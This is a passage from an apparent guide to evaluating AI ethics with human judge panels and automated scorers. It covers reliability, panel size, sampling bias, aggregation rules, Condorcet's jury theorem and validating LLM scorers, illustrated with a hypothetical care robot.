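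The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers agreed much less, with an overall single-judge reliability of about 0.27. A panel of such judges would need 11 members to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 25 to reach 0.90. On the boundaries factor alone, single-judge reliability was 0.087, and a panel would need 42 members to reach 0.80.

These panel sizes are uncertain because they depend on a single-judge figure of 0.45, which was estimated from only 24 cases. A rough 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.08 to 0.72, so a panel could need anywhere from two judges to nearly fifty to reach 0.80. AgreeStat, a statistics guide, advises anyone who has at least five judges and wants a more precise reliability figure to add cases instead of judges, unless cases are more expensive. This advice is about measuring agreement, and five judges may still be too few for a precise score.

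Both formulas also leave out any error that all the judges share. Suppose a robot would have scored 4.2, but every judge reads a flattering summary by its maker that raises each rating by 0.8 points. Three judges might report 5.0 with a margin of 1.24, a range that includes 4.2. A hundred judges would report 5.0 with a margin of 0.10, which excludes 4.2. The score from the hundred judges would be highly reliable but less valid than it looked.

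### What a unanimous panel proves

A small panel can easily miss a large minority. Even if a maker reports that none of five judges objected to the robot's message, a substantial share of people might still object to it.

If a share p of the population would object, the chance that none of n randomly drawn judges does is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share of objectors that the result leaves reasonably possible:

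p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 45% of the population would object, a random panel of five judges would still include no objectors about one time in twenty. The share that gives the same odds is 31% for eight judges, the lower of the two counts given for the roboethics competition, and about 5% for 53, the number of experts who wrote MoReBench's rubrics.

In the test of GenEth, all five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 questions. One of the five was the project's own ethicist. Even when the other four all agree with an answer, up to 53% of ethicists, a majority, could still object to it. That figure assumes the four were chosen at random, but people who agree to help with such a test may be unusually sympathetic to it.

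Asking many questions also produces some unanimity by chance. If 30% of ethicists rejected each of 28 answers, five ethicists chosen at random would still all approve about five of the answers. An evaluator who publishes only the unanimous questions is therefore likely to include some that were unanimous by chance.

The same arithmetic applies to cases. If a panel looks at fifty randomly chosen mornings and finds no message the robot should not have sent, such messages could still occur on up to 5.8% of mornings, or about 21 days a year. Showing that they occur on fewer than one morning in a thousand would take about 3,000 mornings with no such message.

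### Where the judges and cases come from

All of these calculations assume random draws. An evaluator can come fairly close for nurses by drawing names from a professional register, although the nurses who reply may differ from those who don't. Getting close to a random draw is much harder for groups without a list, such as visiting friends.

A panel with one economist can't show how economists in general judge. If she rates the robot two points below everyone else, the cause may be her training, her own experience of caring for a parent, or a misread instruction, and the evaluator has no other economist to compare her with. Three judges from each profession aren't much better. If leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each profession, a comparison of three nurses with three engineers has a margin of error of 1.13 points, so a one-point gap could be chance.

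Large samples help little when people choose whether to take part, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. Suppose half of a town approves of the robot's message to the daughter, but people who approve are twice as likely to answer the maker's online poll. The poll will show about 67% approval. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 100,000 cuts the margin of error from nine percentage points to 0.3, but the result is still about 17 points too high. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of ten points, but its results would center on the true figure of 50%.

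Weighting can correct for traits the evaluator knows about. If the poll attracted too many young people, older people's answers can count for more. But weighting by age won't help if the people who answered are keener on gadgets than others their age. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that significance tests estimate the likelihood of sampling error but do not account for bias in who or what was sampled.

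*Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. This works for cases if the evaluator draws mornings at random from the robot's logs, but not if a designer makes up twenty dilemmas, because nobody can say what population they represent. The score then applies only to those twenty dilemmas. It may still be useful, but the evaluator can't use its standard error to generalize to the robot's ordinary work.

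Close variants of a case add less information than the same number of distinct cases. If the robot does well on one version of the missed tablet, it will probably do well on most versions with other days and drugs, so ten versions may count for little more than one case in the formula. A buyer would also learn little from them about how the robot treats visitors.

### Studies of how to divide a budget

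Evaluators usually have money for a fixed number of ratings, which they can spend on many cases with a few judges each or on fewer cases with many judges each. Machine learning researchers have studied this choice mostly by simulation, because collecting real ratings for every combination would cost too much.

Studies usually use three to five raters per case. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, trace this practice to a 2008 paper that was not about evaluation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated people rating machine-written text and found that common designs, such as three workers and 100 texts, are too small to detect real differences reliably under typical assumptions.

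A 2023 workshop paper, *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, allowed the answers of both people and machines to vary, and found that the number of raters needed to compare two machines depends on how far apart the machines are in quality. A few raters can separate very different machines, but close ones require more raters than researchers usually hire. Detecting a gap half as large requires a standard error half as large, and so about four times as much data. Pandita and Homan (2026) point out in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* that the paper's evidence was entirely simulated.

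Homan and colleagues then fitted the simulation to seven real sets of ratings. They found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. One such measure compares a machine's average answer with the average human answer. With 1,000 items, it needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total. They note that test sets of that size are rare.

*Forest vs Tree* reports more encouraging results on cost. Its simulation starts from a real set of ratings, such as the DICES safety ratings of chatbot conversations. For each imaginary item, it draws the probability of each possible answer from a distribution fitted to the real ratings. It uses those probabilities to generate answers for both a group of human raters and machine A, so A matches the humans as closely as possible. Machine B's probabilities blend the human ones with random noise (30% in the main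 results), so a good test should find that A is better.

The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of items and raters. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. They looked for the smallest budget at which the test detected A's advantage with a p-value of 0.05 or less. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the machines were equally good.

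The best split between raters and items depended mainly on how the researchers measured the match between machine and human answers. Accuracy checks only whether the machine's most common answer is the same as the humans'. Total variation compares the full spread of answers. If six of ten people approve of a message and four object, a machine that approves nine times in ten matches perfectly on accuracy but scores worse on total variation because it objects too rarely. The table lists the smallest successful budget for each measure and, within that budget, the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value. The number of items, in brackets, is the budget divided by the number of raters per item.

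| What people had rated | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 (2,500 items) | 1,000 | 120 (about 8) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 (1,000) | 500 | 80 (about 6) |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 (1,250) | 1,000 | 140 (about 7) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 (250) | 250 | 40 (about 6) |
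| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 (5) | 250 | 240 (about 1) |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough, usually with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, give general readers the same advice in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) and name ethics as one of the subjective areas where the assumption of a single right label fails. For accuracy, they recommend more items instead of more raters.

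*Don't Label Twice* (2024) supports the second recommendation with a theorem. To find the more accurate of two programs that sort things into two categories, it is best to collect one label each for as many samples as possible. The theorem treats labels as noisy, so a second label only helps correct the first. An evaluator who thinks judges disagree because they hold different values needs several judges per case, because the disagreement is part of what the evaluator wants to know.

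The bracketed numbers are a reason for caution about *Forest vs Tree*. For total variation, the best designs used about eight items or fewer, and in one case a single item with 240 raters. One morning is not enough to judge a care robot, however many people watch it. A handful of items is enough in the simulation partly because it adds the same share of noise to machine B's answers on every item. A real robot may be excellent with tablets and terrible with visitors, and a sample of six cases could easily include none with visitors.

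The recommended number of raters also depends on the statistical method. Total variation did best with 40 to 240 raters per item when judged by p-values. But when the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence intervals on the same five sets of ratings, the best number was between one and eight. The recommendation of "more than ten raters" therefore comes from one kind of test and may not apply to a score published with a margin of error.

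### When the same judges rate every case

The simulations by Homan and colleagues and in *Forest vs Tree* treat answers to different cases as independent, as if new people rated each case. On most panels, the same people rate many cases, and each person's leniency carries over from one case to the next. The simulations therefore leave out much of the judge term in the standard error.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters in a simulation using the part of DICES in which every rater judged every conversation. In one version, they drew conversations and raters at random and kept each rater's answers together across conversations. In the other, they drew new raters for each conversation.

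With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis accounted for who gave each rating and 0.019 when it didn't, so ignoring the raters made the evidence look stronger than it was. For another measure, which compares the spread of answers, accounting for the raters raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. The effect was larger for a set of toxic comments that different groups of people had rated in batches of 20. There, accounting for the batches raised the smallest number of ratings that succeeded for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

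These results used 30% noise. With 20%, the machines differed less, and once the researchers kept track of the raters, no number of ratings up to 50,000 was enough to detect the difference in accuracy on DICES. Without tracking, 25,000 ratings had appeared to be enough.

These studies use ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs, mostly to test whether a machine's labels match people's. None is about the ethics of a machine's actions. Homan and colleagues say that their method also works when people rate a machine's own output, as a panel does, but they don't test this. *Forest vs Tree* doesn't check its recommendations against new ratings either, because collecting them was beyond the study's budget.

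Earlier studies disagree on how many judges are needed. *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?* (2016) found that 10 or 11 workers per task was best, whatever the task. *How Many Crowd Workers Do I Need?* (Roitero, La Barbera and colleagues, 2023), which studied ratings of how relevant documents are, found that the number depends on the topic and on how much the workers agree. The second finding is easier to believe, since the Spearman-Brown formula also requires more judges when each one is less reliable.

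An evaluator can get a more relevant number from a pilot in which, for example, eight judges rate the same twenty cases. That is enough for a first estimate of the three variances. The evaluator can then put these into the standard error formula with different numbers of judges and cases to find a combination that gives an acceptable margin within the budget. Statisticians call this a D-study, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes how to use one to choose the number of items and raters. For comparisons between machines, *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, by Basile, Sarvazyan and González, offers free software that simulates a planned evaluation and estimates the smallest difference it could detect.

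The pilot's estimates will be rough. If the leniency of its eight judges has a standard deviation of 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.0. At 1.0, a panel of thirty would have a margin of error from judges of 0.37 points instead of 0.19. It is safer to plan for a figure near the top of the range and stop early if the judges turn out more alike.

### When a small panel is enough

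A panel can do many useful jobs besides estimating what a population thinks. For example, the competition judge's question about an armed thief was useful whether or not that judge was typical of any group.

Small panels are good at finding faults. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 66% with three judges, 83% with five and 97% with ten. Five engineers who all overlook the same things do much worse, so for finding faults a varied panel is more valuable than a large one. A panel that finds no faults has not shown that there are none, since five judges who each have a 5% chance of noticing a fault will all miss it 77% of the time.

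A few people can also draft criteria, because others can read and dispute them. If three nurses propose that the robot should ask about side effects before it reports a missed dose, the merit of the proposal depends on their reasons, not their number. A claim that most nurses would accept the criterion would need a larger sample.

A pilot needs few judges for similar reasons. If two of five people read "acceptable" as "legal", the evaluator should reword the question and doesn't need to know what share of the public would make the same mistake.

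Sometimes a small panel is the whole population. If a care home has four nurses and its manager wants to know whether they accept the robot, the manager can ask all four, and there is no sampling error from the choice of judges. The manager should still ask about a wide range of cases, and should ask again if the staff changes.

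## Combining the ratings and automating the scoring

After the judges rate every case, the evaluator needs an aggregation rule, which turns many ratings into one score. Suppose five judges rate two versions of Martin's care robot from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable).

| System | The five judges' ratings | Mean | Median | Lowest | Ratings of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
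| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| B | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 | 40% |

Systems A and B tie on the mean. A is ahead on the median and the share of high ratings, while B is ahead on the lowest rating. The evaluator can't choose between these measures on statistical grounds alone, because the choice depends on whether four judges' approval can make up for one judge's strong objection.

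### The moral view behind each rule

When ratings are averaged, one judge's strong objection can offset the milder preferences of several others. If three judges each rate A one point above B, a fourth rates them equally, and a fifth rates A three points below B, then A and B have the same mean. Averaging suits a utilitarian, who adds up gains and losses across people. It also assumes that a point is worth the same to every judge and everywhere on the scale, though many people would think that the step from 1 to 2 matters more than the step from 4 to 5.

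The median is the middle rating. The fifth judge could raise A's rating from 1 to 4 without changing the median, so it suits someone who thinks the majority should decide or who suspects that extreme ratings are usually mistakes. It is a bad choice if only the fifth judge would have to live with the robot.

Counting ratings of 4 or more shows how many judges find the robot acceptable. This fits the view that a machine needs people's consent more than their enthusiasm, but the result depends heavily on the cut-off. If the evaluator counts ratings of 3 or more instead, B gets 100% and A gets 80%, which reverses their order.

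Using the lowest rating as the combined score gives every judge a veto. This suits someone who believes in rights, because if the robot seriously wronged Martin, other people's approval doesn't make that acceptable. But accidental vetoes become more likely as the panel grows. If judges give a 1 by mistake 2% of the time, at least one mistaken 1 will appear in 10% of cases with five judges and in 64% with fifty. A workable compromise is to let a very low rating trigger a review, in which other judges read the objection and decide whether it describes a serious wrong.

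Rubrics need an aggregation rule too. *MoReBench* uses a weighted sum, adding points for each desirable criterion a response meets and subtracting points for each undesirable one. If a rubric had 20 desirable criteria weighted +2 and one "critically detrimental" criterion weighted −3, a response that met all 21 would still score about 93 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible response) to 100 (the best). An evaluator who thinks some faults are disqualifying should make those criteria vetoes. A second version of the benchmark's score also penalises length. A model that averages 80 with responses of 2,000 characters drops to 40, below one that averages 50 with responses of 1,000.

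The rule for combining ratings can greatly change a published result. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI models check whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The researchers looked for scenarios in which all five answers failed, since these may point to a fault in the Spec. Among the scenarios where the five models' answers differed most, all five answers failed in 9.7% if failing an answer required objections from a majority of the scorers, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough.

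Evaluators should therefore choose the rule before they see any ratings. Otherwise the maker of A can publish the median rating, the maker of B can publish the lowest, and both can claim to have won.

### Equal weight for judges or for groups

Suppose a panel has 20 relatives of people with care robots, six older people who live with the robots, and four nurses. The relatives give an average rating of 4.5, the older people 2.5, and the nurses 3.5. The combined score is 3.97 if every judge has equal weight and 3.50 if every group does.

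Equal weight per judge is fair if the judges are a random sample of everyone whose opinion should count. But if there are 20 relatives only because they were easier to recruit, the higher score partly reflects that. Equal weight per group corrects this by making each older person count as much as 3.3 relatives. It also makes the score less precise, because a third of it comes from four nurses.

The score also depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. If the evaluator splits the relatives into sons and daughters, and both give the same average, the panel has four groups and the score rises to 3.75, even though no individual rating has changed. Publishing each group's average lets readers apply other weights.

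### Condorcet's jury theorem

An evaluator who follows the majority can cite a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose five judges independently decide whether the robot should have told Martin's daughter, Ruth, that he had missed his tablet, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. It is 0.259 for four and 0.078 for all five. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 such judges would be right about 98% of the time.

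Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting only if the question has a right answer, the judges err independently, and each does better than chance. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time and the majority of 101 only about 2%.

Whether the robot followed its manual has a right answer, but whether it wronged Martin may not, unless the evaluator has assigned a standard that settles the matter. If there is no right answer, a majority vote may still be a fair way to decide what the robot should do, but a larger majority is no more likely to be correct.

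Judges' errors are not independent when something misleads many of them at once, such as a slanted case summary or an assumption they all learned at college. Suppose that in half of all cases every judge follows the same cue, which is right 60% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, and each is also right 60% of the time. The majority of five is then right in 64% of all cases, and even an enormous panel can't be right in more than 80%.

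Automated scorers often make the same errors, which limits how much a panel gains from adding more of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on language questions. They shared so many errors that they were worth only about 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if they were independent, and judges after the fifth added almost nothing. By a common formula, if the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of r, then n judges are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.375, nine judges are worth 2.25 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2.67.

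That study had human labels to check the judges against. Ethics usually has no such labels, so nobody can confirm that a judge does better than chance. Even if judges do better than chance on average, their majority can be less accurate than a single judge. Judges who are right 60% of the time overall might be right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, the majority of 101 judges will be right on nearly all the easy ones and wrong on nearly all the hard ones, or right about 51% of the time overall. The theorem is therefore a good argument for taking a majority when independent judges apply a clear rule, but a poor one when they face a dilemma on which their whole society may be prejudiced.

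### Acting without a consensus

Anderson and Anderson ask for more than a majority. They would not let machines make decisions on which ethicists lack a consensus. They expect this to leave machines plenty to do, partly because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how to treat one another.

They later extended this condition from single decisions to whole areas of work. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they write that a machine should not function autonomously in a domain where it might face questions without an ethical consensus, and they recommend keeping humans involved there. Under this much stricter condition, one contested question about telling relatives could stop a robot from giving medication reminders on its own, even if ethicists agreed about every other reminder.

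The condition also needs an aggregation rule, because "consensus" can mean several things. In the test of GenEth, Anderson and Anderson counted a majority of the five ethicists as a consensus, so all 28 questions passed. Only 17 would have passed if they had required unanimity, so whether a machine may act on the other 11 depends on the rule.

A more serious objection is that doing nothing is also a choice. Another contributor, Fabio Fossa, imagines a robot that feeds a very ill patient of sound judgement who decides to stop eating and let herself die. Even if ethicists disagree about what the robot should do, it can't avoid taking a side. It overrides her if it keeps feeding her, and it helps her to die if it stops. Calling a human may help, but somebody has to decide what the robot does until the human arrives. Ben Byford, also a contributor, points out that a self-driving car may have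 no time to ask anyone.

Keeping the robot out of the home has drawbacks too. Without it, perhaps nobody would notice that Martin had stopped taking his tablets. The Andersons argue that there are too few human carers and that it is better to build machines for this work than not, provided they behave ethically.

The Andersons have a reasonable answer for many ordinary cases. If a patient asks for a fourth glass of wine, and the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot should contact the doctor instead of bringing the wine. The contributors' other answers show how hard full consensus would be to find, even on this question. Adam Poulsen would have a care robot always put wellbeing before pleasure. Erica Neely thinks a care robot should probably refuse, but that the harm to a patient's health would matter much less in palliative care.

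*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mentions that some people suggest machines should decide such dilemmas at random. That treats the two sides evenly but can still wrong the patient. It makes more sense to have the panel rate, as a separate case, a fallback for when the judges disagree. Five of ten judges might want the robot to tell Ruth and five might want it to stay silent, but nine might accept it asking Martin first. The robot can then use the fallback that most of them accept. If the judges also split on the fallback, the evaluator should report that whoever sets the robot's default is taking a side.

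### Checking an automated scorer

Scoring one model on *MoReBench*'s 500 public scenarios requires 11,450 decisions about whether a response meets a criterion. At a minute each, these would take a person about 190 hours, so the researchers used an automated scorer. They first had two experts independently mark three models' responses to 100 scenarios. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75. The researchers then picked one expert at random and treated that person's marks as correct for 7,176 response-criterion pairs.

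The researchers compared the scorers with these marks using macro-F1. F1 for criteria marked as met combines the share of the scorer's "met" marks that the expert also gave with the share of the expert's "met" marks that the scorer also gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the same calculation for criteria marked as not met. The researchers calculated macro-F1 separately for each of the three models and each of the two types of scenario, then kept the lowest of the five results. This veto-like rule is sensible because a good average can't make up for a scorer's unfair treatment of one model. They chose GPT-oss-120b, which got 76.29%. The best scorer, GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, got 77.46% but cost $156.12 to run instead of $1.91.

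A kappa of 0.75 and a macro-F1 of 76% are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. If two judges mark the same share of criteria as met, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2. By that formula, the two experts would have a macro-F1 of about 87.5% with each other, and the scorer's 76.29% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53. This comparison slightly understates the scorer's performance, because 76.29% is its worst figure of five. Still, the scorer probably agreed with an expert noticeably less than another expert did.

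Picking one expert at random also makes the reference rating arbitrary wherever the two disagreed, which could be up to about 900 of the 7,176 pairs. On those pairs, a scorer that matched the other expert lost marks. Comparing the scorer with each expert separately would have required no extra ratings and would have shown whose judgement it was reproducing.

In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) settled their experts' disagreements by discussion instead. They tested nine models on 1,058 Chinese-language scenarios drawn from professional rules for mental health services. A simulated user pressured the model for up to 15 turns, and the conversation ended as soon as an automated scorer flagged a violation. Two experts independently checked 100 conversations and agreed on 92, with a kappa of 0.83. The scorer was 87.0% accurate against the experts' final verdicts,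 with an F1 of 89.9%.

The published percentages imply that the experts found violations in 65 of the 100 conversations. The scorer caught 58 of these, but it also flagged six of the 35 conversations that the experts had cleared, or 17%. These false alarms matter most for a model that behaves well. The scorer flagged GPT-5.5 in 31% of scenarios, the lowest rate of the nine models, but if the scorer's error rates were the same for every model, the experts would have found violations in only about 19%.

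That correction can't be right for every model, because it would raise the rate for ChatCounselor, a specialised mental health model, from the 94% of scenarios the scorer flagged to 107%. The scorer's error rates must differ between models, or differ from what the 100 conversations suggest. An evaluator comparing models should check the scorer on a separate sample of conversations from each one. This matters even more here because the scorer, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the nine models under test and played the simulated user.

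### Fifteen counsellors and four scorers

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a larger panel. Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 simulated Japanese-language sessions in which one AI counselled another, with eight to ten ratings per session. Four AI models each scored the same sessions three times. The study measured counselling quality, which overlaps only partly with ethics, but the AI models were recent and the comparison was careful.

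All four scorers rated overall quality higher than the expert panel did, by between 1.17 and 1.93 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for overall quality in the three kinds of session. In "structured" sessions, the AI counsellor had instructions to explore the client's situation in a set order and reflect twice before each question.

| AI counsellor | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
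|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, minimal instructions | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo, structured | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Claude 3 Opus, structured | 3.25 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.53 |

Subtracting a point or two could correct for the scorers' generosity, but not for how they ranked the counsellors. The experts clearly preferred GPT-4-turbo with structured instructions to the same model with minimal ones, and three of the four scorers reversed that order. An evaluator who had used GPT-5.5 to choose between the two would have picked the counsellor that the experts liked less.

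In their written reasons, the scorers often rewarded a respectful tone, coherent structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained of directive counselling and shallow attention to emotion. This may explain why they disagreed. Repeating the scoring wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a scorer can give the same wrong answer every time. Reliability between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 across the scorers and scales.

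A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales, so one or two experts would have been a poor check on the scorers. The reliability was 0.03 on the fifth scale, which covers how the counsellor responds to a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the experts had little to judge on that scale, and a scorer's distance from the panel there means very little.

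### Disagreement among automated scorers

Evaluators sometimes use several automated scorers to avoid relying on one. *SpecEval* (2025) recommends this after finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash was its most permissive scorer and GPT-4.1 its strictest, and that both slightly favoured their own answers.

Zhang and colleagues' three scorers also differed in how often they flagged problems. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of scorers agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and kappa for all three was 0.42.

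Zhang and colleagues read some of the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the Model Spec. In one, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude objected to the omission. In another, Claude accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans, but o3 objected that it had no disclaimer about financial advice. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had disagreed about disclaimers in much the same way.

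A majority vote on such cases hides a fault in the rule that the Spec's writers could fix. Sending these cases to people is more useful, because they can decide what the rule should mean and reword it. Agreement between the three scorers is harder to interpret, because scorers trained on similar data may share an error, as the nine AI judges did.

### How a small panel's bias spreads

An evaluator can use human ratings to correct an automated scorer as well as to check it. Suppose the scorer gives 5,000 answers an average of 4.5, and a panel rates a random 200 of them an average of 1.3 points lower than the scorer did. The corrected score is then 3.2. If the differences between the scorer and the panel have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correction has a margin of error of 0.14 points, however many answers the scorer has rated. The corrected score estimates the average the panel would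 have given all the answers, so it includes any bias the panel has.

That bias can be large. Suppose two experts consider any message to a relative a breach of privacy. They label 100 cases, including 20 that involve such a message, and label all 20 as breaches. A wider panel would have accepted 15 of them. The evaluator adjusts the scorer's instructions until its labels match the experts' on 95 of the 100 cases, then runs it on 10,000 new ones. About 2,000 of these involve a message to a relative, and the scorer labels as breaches roughly 1,500 that the wider panel would have accepted.

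The robot's score is now about 15 percentage points too low by the wider panel's standard. A reader couldn't detect this from the margin of error, which is at most one point with 10,000 cases, or from the 95% agreement with experts that the evaluator can truthfully report. Wang and colleagues used their scorer to judge 9,522 conversations after two experts from the same collaborating institution had checked it. The experts' shared affiliation doesn't show that they were biased, but the check could have missed a bias they shared.

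The best protection is a second panel that had no part in adjusting the scorer. Its members should come from different places and include people the first panel left out, such as relatives or older people who live with robots. If the scorer matches the first panel much better than the second, it has probably learned the first panel's opinions. The evaluator should also repeat this comparison when the scorer's version changes or it starts to rate a new kind of machine.

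### What to publish

Readers can find many of these problems themselves if the evaluator gives them enough to work with. A report on a panel's score should include:

- **Recruitment.** Readers need to know who chose the judges, how many declined, what they were paid and what interests they declared. Kiuchi and colleagues list their experts' qualifications and disclose that some were co-authors and that the lead author heads the organisation that funded the study.
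- **Instructions.** These include the exact question, the standard, the description of each point on the scale and the material the judges saw. For an automated scorer, they also include its version, settings and full prompt.
- **Individual ratings.** With a code in place of each judge's name, readers can try another aggregation rule or leave out a judge with a conflict of interest. They can take the project's own ethicist out of GenEth's results only because the Andersons published each ethicist's answers.
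- **Agreement.** The figures should come from before any discussion and include exact agreement as well as kappa or a similar statistic. An automated scorer needs a comparison with each human judge as well as with their average.
- **Intervals.** The margin of error should cover the choice of judges as well as the choice of cases, and should include the uncertainty from any human check of a scorer.
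- **Dissenting reasons.** Judges who gave unusually low ratings should have theirs printed in their own words.

The evaluator should also record the aggregation rule and the main analyses in public before collecting any ratings, and label anything added later. Kiuchi and colleagues did this for their main analyses.

Judges' reasons for dissenting are probably the easiest item to leave out, because they don't fit in a table. But a buyer would want to know whether the judge who gave system A a 1 had misread the case or was the only one to notice that Martin had asked the robot to keep his health private.
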